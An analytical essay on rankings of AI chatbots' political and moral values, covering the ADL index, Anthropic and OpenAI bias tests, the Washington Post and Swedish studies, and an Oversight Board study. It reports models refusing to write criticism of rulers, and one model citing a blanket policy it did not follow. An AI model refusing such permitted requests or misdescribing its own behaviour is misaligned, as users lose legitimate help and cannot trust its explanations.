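Reputation matters to at least some developers. After SpeechMap published a low score for one of xAI's models, someone from the company asked for a retest. But Kelley and Simmons note that this pressure depends on how the developer regards the ranker. Elon Musk has campaigned against the ADL and, as Gizmodo reports, later said that it "hates Christians". A low ADL score is unlikely to embarrass someone who thinks that, and might please customers who agree.

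Developers do not face elections, so their nearest equivalent to domestic politics is pressure from legislators, regulators, campaigners and their own staff. The ADL's results have reached the records of at least one policy body, the OECD, whose monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes the entry *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official views. Such an entry makes the result easier for officials to find but puts little pressure on xAI by itself.

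Market pressure could affect developers more than it affects governments, since a customer can change chatbots much more easily than a citizen can change countries. But it only works if buyers care enough about the ranked quality to give up some convenience or performance for it. They must also want what the ranker wants. A buyer who wants a chatbot that never lectures its users might prefer the models the ADL ranks lowest.

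Repeating a ranking matters for all three kinds of pressure. Kelley and Simmons consider recurring comparison the most important source of a ranking's influence (*The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, 2019). SpeechMap updates its scores as developers release models, so a developer can expect another result soon. The ADL's index will create the same expectation only if the ADL keeps repeating it.

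### Can an openly partisan ranking be legitimate?

A ranker that promotes a cause could argue that its ranking is legitimate without being neutral, because it declares its standard and anyone who disagrees can publish a rival ranking. American interest groups have long rated members of Congress this way. A supporter of gun control can treat a politician's high score from the National Rifle Association as a reason to vote against that politician. On this view, readers learn more from several rankings with declared commitments than from one that claims to be neutral.

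Other groups already rank AI models in competition with the ADL, SpeechMap and The Future of Free Speech. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, combined four methods into one ranking of political bias. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes how Americans judged the slant of anonymised answers on 30 political issues. All these groups are free to publish, but they do not have equal influence. The ADL dates from 1913 and has regional offices, while SpeechMap relies on volunteers and donations.

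The defence also depends on readers knowing what the standard is. The ADL's announcement names its anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist categories and counts the first two as antisemitism, but its headline mentions only antisemitism and extremism.

Press headlines left out more. The index received coverage from The Algemeiner, JNS, Gizmodo, Digitpatrox, Jewish Insider (*ADL rates Anthropic's Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism*, 2026), Tom's Guide (*Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*), and Australian Jewish News (*AI models struggle to detect antisemitism*). None of the seven main headlines mentions anti-Zionism, and only the Tom's Guide headline mentions extremism. This is a small sample, mostly of Jewish and technology outlets, but the ADL would want to reach their readers.

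The articles themselves are usually more precise. The Algemeiner and Tom's Guide name all three categories. Jewish Insider uses "anti-Zionist" in its subheading, but its first sentence describes the subject as bias against "Jews and Israel". Gizmodo distinguishes antisemitic rhetoric from anti-Zionist rhetoric.

Some coverage also misstated what the scores measured. Gizmodo's subheading called Grok "the most anti-Semitic chatbot", and Digitpatrox's headline was similar. But a chatbot that writes whatever users request could come last on the ADL's test without volunteering an antisemitic remark. Grok had volunteered some in July 2025, but the index did not measure that. Australian Jewish News left the ranking out of its headline and reported that the models struggle in general, which is close to the ADL's first finding.

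All seven outlets said near the top that the ADL was involved. Readers who know the organisation well may work out its standard from its name, but research on ratings of politicians suggests that many readers cannot. In *Heuristic Projection*, Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz asked 3,178 Americans to place prominent interest groups on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40% of the answers were "don't know", and people who did answer tended to assume that a group shared their own politics.

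The researchers then showed people how a real group had rated their own member of Congress. Seeing the rating made people 0.3 percentage points less accurate about how the member had voted on a related bill in one survey, and 1.7 points more accurate in a second. A favourable rating raised support for the member even among people who disagreed with the group on the issue. The defence of partisan rankings assumes that such people would count the group's approval against the member, but they did not.

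Participants in these survey experiments saw a group's name and score without an explanation of its position. Readers of a headline about antisemitism learn more than that, so their likely mistake is narrower. Someone who opposes antisemitism but considers anti-Zionism a legitimate political view may assume that the ADL makes the same distinction, and choose a chatbot on that basis. The ADL could reduce this risk by putting all three categories in the name of the score, so that a headline writer would have to remove them deliberately.

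### What the campus report cards achieved

The ADL presents its AI index as an extension of its work on universities. Since 2024 it has published an annual Campus Antisemitism Report Card, which grades American colleges on their policies, Jewish life on campus, and conduct and climate. The share with an A or B rose from 23.5% of 85 colleges in 2024 to 41% of 135 in 2025 and 58% of 150 in March 2026 (ADL, 2026). The 2026 share later rose to 61% after the ADL consulted colleges and revised 11 grades.

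The ADL (2026) also credits the report card with specific changes. Temple University rewrote its conduct code to include ADL recommendations, and its president publicly credited the report card. The ADL's New York and New Jersey office now deals regularly with university presidents, whom it rarely reached before. Members of Congress have cited the grades. In 2026, 133 of the 150 colleges took part in the assessment.

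Colleges care about their grades. Brandeis University (2025) publicised its A, and the chancellor of the University of California, Los Angeles, celebrated a rise from D to B. This is the reputational pressure that Kelley and Simmons describe. It is harder to tell how much of the overall improvement the report card caused.

The ADL acknowledges that new criteria and additional colleges complicate comparisons between years. Half of the 135 colleges graded in 2025 improved in 2026, so the added colleges cannot account for the whole rise. But the grades depend partly on incidents, which fell as protests over the war in Gaza subsided. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 the ADL counted 83% fewer campus rallies with rhetoric it considers antisemitic. Some colleges raised their grades partly by sending in missing information, according to JNS.

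Colleges were also under much stronger pressure from elsewhere. The Forward's *ADL's campus antisemitism report card rewards some* reports that Columbia, Brown, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Virginia received higher grades after settling with the Trump administration to protect their federal funding. Cornell agreed to pay $60 million but got a C. Shira Goodman, who leads the ADL's work on education, said that some of the administration's policies may have affected campuses, and therefore the grades. The ADL had also filed several lawsuits against colleges. A better test of the report card would compare graded colleges with similar ungraded ones, as Kelley and Simmons did with countries.

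Better grades do not necessarily mean students are better off. In a survey the ADL published with the 2026 grades, 48.3% of non-Jewish students said they had witnessed or experienced anti-Jewish behaviour in the past year. The ADL concluded that policy changes had not fully reached students' daily lives. The survey figure covers a single year, so it cannot show whether conditions improved. Several Jewish campus groups have called the project oversimplified. Goodman said some groups find it makes their relations with the college harder, while others benefit from having the ADL act as the "bad cop".

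Some of the changes are also good only by the ADL's standard. The ADL praises Georgetown University for publicly rejecting a student vote to boycott Israel. Someone who considers such a boycott legitimate protest would see the rejection as harmful, and would worry more about the report card if it were effective.

The AI index avoids one weakness of the report cards because it grades chatbots' answers instead of their developers' policies. A college can improve its grade with a policy that students never notice, but a developer has to change what its chatbot writes. That change may reach millions of users, including many who do not share the ADL's definition of antisemitism.

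## Standards that people with different values might share

A user who rejects the ADL's definition of antisemitism has little reason to follow its ranking, however carefully it tested the models. Some people conclude that a value ranking is acceptable only if people on all sides of the contested questions could accept the standard it uses. For example, a supporter and an opponent of abortion will not agree on the best answer to whether abortion is wrong, but they might agree that a chatbot should help each of them write to a politician equally well.

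The idea of a shared standard comes from liberal political philosophy. John Rawls argued that people in a free society will always hold conflicting but reasonable views, and that the state should not promote one view of life over the others. The same argument suggests that a ranking should not rest on one side's beliefs if it changes what millions of people read, even though the ranker is not a state. The main candidates for a shared standard are political balance, human rights law and public opinion. Each sounds acceptable in the abstract, but getting opponents to accept the rules that turn it into a score is a harder test.

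### How two developers measure balance

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policy and another to defend the Republican one. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and direct questions about what the model would support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both replies are equally deep, engaged and well supported, so a model that writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The other two are how often replies acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

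Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as roughly level. The other measures would rank them differently. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies and Grok 4 in 34%, but Grok almost never refused, while Opus refused 5% of requests. Newer models are not clearly more even-handed, judging by the Center for AI Safety's 2026 test.

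Anthropic was using one of its own models to grade its competitors, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the graders apply the rules consistently, though they could share a mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but never did what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on what the grader counts as engaging with a request.

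The set-up also favoured Claude slightly. Claude ran with its usual system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), which tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Gemini still came first, but the five-point gap between Claude and GPT-5 might have been smaller if both had received similar instructions.

OpenAI measures something different. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), each of 100 topics has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the US border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't protecting the border. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased,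 and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI tested only its own models, so the result is not a ranking, although anyone with the rubric could make one.

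OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased, and if only one in 1,000 were political, up to 10% could be.

The two tests can give the same chatbot very different scores. Suppose a chatbot flatters everyone, telling an angry conservative that the country is being invaded and an angry liberal that the border is racist, with equal energy and equally good evidence. It could score well on Anthropic's even-handedness measure because it treats both users alike, but it would score badly on OpenAI's test because it amplifies each user's slant. People on both sides might prefer OpenAI's rule in this case, but they might prefer Anthropic's when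 they want help with a campaign speech.

A liberal and a conservative could probably both accept that a model should treat their views on income tax equally. They are less likely to agree on which topics deserve equal treatment. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to make the best case for "most viewpoints" on request. Somebody must decide where consensus exists and which viewpoints fall outside "most", and people who consider transgender rights a settled matter will decide differently from people who do not.

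### One-sided in America, neutral in Sweden

Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to contradict each other about ChatGPT. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation, Schaul (2026) asked six models political questions on subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college, and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one.

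The other study, led by Chalmers University of Technology, had six models write about 107 issues in Sweden's September election. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that GPT mostly produced neutral, balanced texts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, gives the details. The team combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), for 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five positions from "only pro" to "only con", with refusals as a sixth category. On 77 of the 107 issues, at least half of GPT's responses to the neutral framing were neutral or ambivalent.

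The table compares the five developers in both studies. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the model versions and percentages for the Washington Post test.

| Developer | Model in the Post's test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Model in the Swedish study | Issues with mostly neutral texts, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 80% | GPT Chat Latest | 77 |
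| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 70% | V4 Pro | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 40% | Grok 4.3 | 9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 |

The two studies agree fairly well except on OpenAI. In both, Google's models are the most balanced among the other four developers, and DeepSeek's is one-sided. Grok looks more balanced in the Post's column than it should, because the column omits answers with only right-leaning arguments, and Grok gave more of those than any other model. It is unclear why OpenAI is the most one-sided developer in one study and the most neutral in the other.

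One possible reason is that the model versions differed. Schaul tested GPT-5.5, while Bruinsma and colleagues tested the version that OpenAI labels "chat latest", dated May 2026. OpenAI may have tuned the two differently. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said the same about Gemini's few one-sided answers.

The tasks also differed. The Post limited models to 30 words and told them not to write in the first person, which makes it hard for a model to explain that it doesn't take sides. The Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many of the tasks, such as writing a report or a summary, are suited to surveying the arguments. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more room for context. But Gemini fitted both sides into 93% of its short answers, so the limit does not make balance impossible. The limit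 also can't be the only source of the left-leaning results, because the Post took its questions from a 2025 study that used older models and allowed longer answers, and Americans still perceived most of those answers as left-leaning.

The definitions of balance conflict. Schaul counted an answer as two-sided if it contained arguments from both sides, even if it clearly favoured one. Bruinsma and colleagues would label such a text "mostly pro" or "mostly con". Their neutral category also includes texts that merely describe a proposal or are unclear. An explanation of how a wealth tax works would count as neutral in the Swedish study, while the Post's method can only be applied when there is a position to record.

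Their other categories measure agreement with the proposition rather than left or right, so "pro" can mean support for higher taxes or for more deportations. Under neutral framing, no model opposed any proposition in more than half of its texts, which could be due to the wording. The draft's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which leans towards yes.

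The same opinions could also make a model look partisan in one country and moderate in another. GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care, a left-wing position in the United States, but tax-funded health care is a given in the Swedish list, which covers whether central government should run it.

The opinions a model expresses may change with the language it is using. Notes from Poland's *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish finds academic study* (2025) describes research by Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda, who found ChatGPT more conservative in Polish than in Swedish. They think the model reflects attitudes in the texts from each country. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots favoured certain Danish parties when asked how to vote, and placed them at the centre or to the left of it. A ranker cannot use the same definition of the political middle for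 every country.

Even within one country, it is difficult to measure which party a model is closest to. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each model's position on an issue from −2 to +2, and scored eight parties on the same scale without the 0. A model's distance from a party is the average gap between their scores. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates.

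A perfectly neutral model would score 0 on every issue. A party that mildly agrees or disagrees with everything would be 1 point away from it, and a party that does so strongly would be 2 points away. The neutral model would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever those answers are. GPT's distances from the eight parties range only from 1.52 to 1.78, so which party it appears closest to may depend more on how strongly that party answers than on GPT's politics.

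Neither study alone can settle the question about OpenAI. Schaul had a second model check five runs of each question, and it agreed with the hand labels 98% of the time. Bruinsma and colleagues ran each prompt once and had not finished checking their labels against those of human readers. Someone could tell the explanations apart by giving both OpenAI models the same American questions, with and without the word limit.

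### Neutrality by degrees

The problem may go beyond measurement. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be truly neutral. A moderate position is still a position, they say, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's effects are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. The researchers also argue on technical grounds that people choose a model's training data and rate its answers, and their biases affect the result.

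These arguments still allow some chatbots to be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a chatbot can decline the question, avoid it by supplying related facts, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or state its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's views, or come with documentation of its leanings. A market of many models with different biases can offer a balance that no single model has.

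Each method has drawbacks. Refusing is safe and fair but not useful. Presenting every reasonable view gives users more choice, but the answers get long, someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims may gain respectability. In the Post's test, for example, only Gemini offered an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. A ranker who rewards two-sided answers would count that as a success, but many people on both the left and the right would not.

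This helps explain why tests of balance give conflicting results. Anthropic's even-handedness score mainly rewards treating opposite users alike, while the Post's categories reward presenting several viewpoints. A ranker must choose between these standards, even if both are called "neutrality". Fisher and colleagues would prefer that developers describe a model's leanings on a label than have models compete for first place on a benchmark.

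They also reject balance for some questions. In their test, models were supposed to answer directly when asked about a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually presented several viewpoints (69%) or avoided the question (17%), which counted against it. Presenting several viewpoints would have been correct for a question about tax. A ranker who wants to treat some matters as settled needs a basis for choosing them, and human rights treaties are an obvious one.

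### Human rights law

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, which makes it a better candidate for a shared standard than any think tank's definition. It also has a procedure for hard cases. A state may restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests:

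1. **Legality.** A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. **Necessity.** The state must need the restriction to achieve that aim, and the restriction must go no further than the aim requires.

Thailand's lèse-majesté law makes it a crime to insult the king. The law is published, and its defenders can say it aims to protect public order or the king's reputation. But punishing people for political criticism goes much further than either aim requires, so the law fails the third test. The UN committee that monitors the treaty holds that laws against criticising the authorities are incompatible with it.

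In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether such laws affect what models write. It used Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties to help choose five places that enforce these laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It used seven prompts about four leaders or institutions in each place and ran every prompt five times on ten models, from an Australian internet address. Technical failures reduced the 14,000 planned responses to 13,524.

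Two of the prompts were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten places.

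The other five prompts showed no such gap in refusals. For both groups of places, the models refused 41% of requests for yes-or-no opinions and more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence. When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in permissive places, but also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive ones, often because of the risk to the protester.

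Models sometimes cited the law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned lèse-majesté, although the request came from Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it made no such material about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. Local law also may not fully explain the pattern, since Taiwan strongly protects speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Models may have learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive.

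The Board published rates for each model but declined to draw conclusions about any one of them. Its reasons were that models change often, that it used few prompts, and that it could not tell whether the results came from training data, deliberate restriction or something else. This caution seems justified, because the report is inconsistent. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, but one of its tables lists a 25% refusal rate for that model on Taiwan.

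A reader who ranked the models anyway would put Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast joint first, because by the text's figures they never refused to criticise anyone. These two also produced violent material most readily, and Gemini 3 Flash supplied justifications for violence against the authorities 46% of the time. The treaty allows restrictions on incitement to violence, and the Board has told Meta to remove such posts, so a ranking that followed human rights law could not be based on openness alone.

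### From states to chatbots

The treaty binds states, not AI developers. A company whose chatbot declines to write a flyer has not banned the flyer, because the user can still write it alone or use another chatbot. A protester in Thailand, by contrast, is bound by Thai criminal law. Developers may also have speech rights. Fisher and colleagues point to US Supreme Court rulings that treat a platform's moderation decisions as protected speech.

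The Board bases its case on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These give companies a responsibility to respect human rights and to look for ways of doing so when governments make conflicting demands, though they are not a treaty. The argument is stronger because many companies build products on the same few models, so the same refusal can appear in a search tool, a writing assistant and a customer service program whose users don't know which model is behind them.

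Some parts of the three tests are easy to apply to AI models. A developer can publish clear rules and follow them, which is roughly what legality requires. Claude Sonnet 4's supposed policy on world leaders would fail this test because the model did not apply it consistently. Necessity is harder to apply. A court can compare a ban with a milder law, but a ranker would have to decide whether a short refusal, an added warning or a less biting limerick is the least restrictive way to avoid some harm.

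The law also doesn't address most of the differences between chatbots. It protects a person's right to argue for or against a wealth tax, but it does not determine whether a model should volunteer an opinion on one or add counterarguments to an essay. The Board counted a balanced reply to a yes-or-no question as a refusal. That label may be sensible for a study of compliance, but Article 19 does not make "yes" a better answer than a fair summary of both sides.

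Countries also agree on the treaty less than its membership suggests. Saudi Arabia has not joined it, and China signed but never ratified it. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement, but the United States refused to be bound by it where it conflicts with American free speech protections. This disagreement is similar to the one between the ADL and The Future of Free Speech, which judged developers' policies against the same body of law. Human rights law is therefore most useful for identifying a specific failure, such as a model refusing to criticise governments that punish criticism. It is much less useful for deciding how to rank two models that don't have that failure.

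### Public opinion and the choice of survey

Public opinion avoids the need for experts to decide what is reasonable. In its simplest form, a ranker gives a model the same multiple-choice questions as a survey, many times over, and compares the two sets of answers. If *p* is the share of people who chose an option and *m* is the share of the model's answers that did, one measure of closeness is

closeness = 1 − ½ × (sum of |*p* − *m*| over all the options).

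A score of 1 means the two sets match exactly. Suppose 55% of people in a survey favour the death penalty and 45% oppose it. A model that always says "favour" scores 0.55, and one that always says "oppose" scores 0.45. A model that picks at random with equal odds scores 0.95. A model that says "favour" in 55 of 100 conversations and "oppose" in the other 45 scores 1, but each user would see only one of these opinions. A model that explains both sides and declines to choose gets no score unless the ranker invents a rule for it.

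A different survey can reverse the order. If 20% of people in another country favoured the death penalty and 80% opposed it, the model that always opposes it would score 0.80 and the one that always favours it 0.20. Such a reversal is plausible. Schaul notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty even though Gallup has found majority support for it among Americans for decades. Europeans might find the same answers unremarkable.

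Scoring models separately for each country and language would respect national differences, but it would also reward a chatbot for adopting each country's prejudices. Where criticising the ruler is a crime, people may not tell a pollster what they think, and a model that matched the survey would then understate public criticism too. A worldwide average weighted by population would give India far more influence than Sweden, while one that weighted countries equally would give each Swede far more influence than each Indian. Opinion also changes, so a model that was close to the public at its release may not stay close, even if its answers remain the same.

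Researchers can instead let the public judge the answers, as the Polarization Research Lab did in the study that supplied the Post's questions. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models by eight companies. The raters perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Andrew Hall of Stanford, who worked on the study, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's views. This is encouraging evidence that Americans who disagree about policy can still agree on how a chatbot should talk about it. But Fisher and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. The preference for neutrality may depend on whether people are judging an answer for a survey or choosing a chatbot to use every day.

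A model can also seem slanted and still be accurate. As The Decoder points out, some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model that becomes more balanced on those questions may also become less truthful. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor interviewed by Schaul, considers neutrality only one of the values that matter and worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. People who share her view would not accept a ranking that rewards neutrality alone, even if most survey respondents did.

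### Balance as a condition of sale

An executive order that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 turned one version of balance into a purchasing rule for the US government. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into their answers unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them.

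In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply documents such as their acceptable use rules and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. A vendor that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

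The rules don't specify a passing score or a particular ranking. A developer can largely satisfy the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. This is similar to the openness about bias that Fisher and colleagues recommend. The order forbids deliberate partisanship, but a model can lean left because of the text it learned from, so a result like the Post's would not prove a breach.

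Opponents of the administration still have grounds to reject the standard. The order's two principles might appeal to almost anyone, but its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it names no counterpart on the right. That choice shows which failures most concern the government. Schaul reports that Democrats fear the order could tilt AI to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* agrees that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, but warns that political pressure to make them more conservative would also undermine trust.

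This pressure makes a good score for balance commercially valuable. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's even-handedness results alongside the new procurement rules, when complaints of bias had become a serious business risk for AI companies. A developer that sells to the government can now use a published score as evidence that it complies with those rules. Unless it keeps a separate version for federal customers, any changes it makes to improve the score will also reach its other users, including those in countries where the American idea of balance makes little sense.

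## The case against ranking values at all

A good score for balance can help a company win government contracts, so it matters whether anyone should score models on their values. Some critics argue that nobody should, because contested questions have no agreed correct answers, a model's values may change with the wording of a question, and nobody gave the rankers the authority to judge.

### No answer key

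LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, such as a set of labelled photographs and the percentage a program labels correctly. To score ethics this way, a researcher would need a set of situations and the morally correct response to each.

Some researchers have looked to moral dilemmas for questions with right answers. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it to a track where it will kill one. In a variant, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge. A utilitarian who wants as few deaths as possible would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing treats a person merely as a means. Philosophers use these cases to bring out disagreements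 between moral theories, so the cases have no right answers by design, and a model cannot pass or fail them.

Others have turned to surveys. The Moral Machine, an online experiment by MIT, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A researcher could score a model by how closely its choices match the average response. LaCroix and Luccioni object that such a score measures agreement with a group of people and doesn't show that the group is right. The same objection applies to any ranking that judges models against public opinion.

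The rest of their argument comes from metaethics, which studies what moral claims are. Moral realists believe that "murder is wrong" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Other philosophers believe such claims only express attitudes, or are all false because there are no objective values. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take a side, but they point out that an ethics benchmark makes the highly contentious assumption that moral facts exist and researchers can know them. They add that even if realism is true, no test can cover every situation a model will encounter, and the rare situations it misses may be the most harmful.

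They suggest that researchers talk about values instead, because that makes researchers say which values they mean and whose. A researcher would then claim only that a model aligns with particular values in a particular context.

This is a strong argument against a league table of the most ethical models, but it is weaker against most value rankings, which are narrower. The ADL scores how well chatbots counter antisemitism and extremism as it defines them, so it has already stated much of what LaCroix and Luccioni want to know. A standard can also be usable without objective facts behind it, just as judges can rank figure skaters without believing in objective facts about grace. And a test that doesn't cover every situation can still usefully identify models that fail. The argument does show that the model that best fits an evaluator's values isn't necessarily the best model, a distinction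 that is easy to miss in a ranked list.

### Measures that contain values

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova defends research that depends on value judgements. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if it reports a causal or statistical relationship and at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. One example is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can time a commute with a clock, but they must decide whether well-being means feeling good, being satisfied with life, or functioning well. The claim that Claude counters antisemitism better than Grok has a similar structure.

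One way to remove the value judgement is to make the claim conditional, as in "if antisemitism includes anti-Zionism, then Claude counters it better than Grok." Alexandrova associates this approach with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted scientists to estimate how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. She replies that scientists must still choose which standards to test. Adopting their community's definition doesn't settle the choice, because people within a community disagree, and there are too many definitions to test them all.

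Researchers could also leave value judgements to philosophers or democratic bodies, but these judgements come up throughout a study, and researchers often learn facts that bear on them. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutional care harms orphans. Similarly, an ADL researcher who has spent years studying extremist groups might recognise a phrase as hateful when most people would not.

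Alexandrova warns of two dangers. The first, *imposition*, occurs when a measure relies on a view that the people it affects have good reason to reject. The second, *inattention*, occurs when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She recalls a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. People who rank models make a similar mistake if they average two scores with equal weights and regard the result as neutral.

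Her three rules are to uncover the value judgements in a method, check whether they hold up when people disagree about values, and consult the relevant parties. A ranker could apply the second rule by scoring the models with and without the most disputed prompts. If Claude led the ADL's index even without the anti-Zionist prompts, people who reject the ADL's definition of antisemitism would have less reason to dismiss the result.

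Alexandrova also doubts that competition between rival measures is enough. Well-being research already has many definitions, yet researchers often pick one because it is easy to use or because their field has always used it. This is a problem for the argument that partisan rankings are acceptable because anyone who objects can publish another, since critics may do so without examining the values in the first one. According to The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she thinks researchers earn trust by making value judgements that they can justify in public. A ranker can do this for a single measure, but would need a further justification for combining several measures into one list.

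### Short answers, long answers and assigned roles

Models' answers may vary too much to rank, even against a well-justified standard. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this for the Political Compass, the quiz that TrackingAI uses. Most earlier studies, it found, had forced models to pick one of the quiz's options. Models gave substantively different answers without being forced. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing, when the statements were paraphrased, and when the models could write freely.

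These models are now obsolete, and some researchers still defend the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses its 62 statements and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on a range of questionnaires. Both findings could be correct, since a model may lean left on every questionnaire while its answers to individual statements change. The questionnaires would then show which way the model leans, but ranking it against other left-leaning models requires knowing how far it leans.

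Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models favoured in short and long answers. They gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short version, a model only chose between two actions. Each action reflected certain values, so the choices showed which of 301 values the model tended to favour. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred, and they inferred its preferences from the order.

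The preferences in short and long answers correlated only weakly. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly strengthened the correlation. The long answers were also less consistent on 63 questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas. This is a problem for value rankings, which mostly concern public issues. But the models were small by current standards, with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Choosing an action and ordering arguments are also different tasks, so a weak correlation does not prove that the model's values changed.

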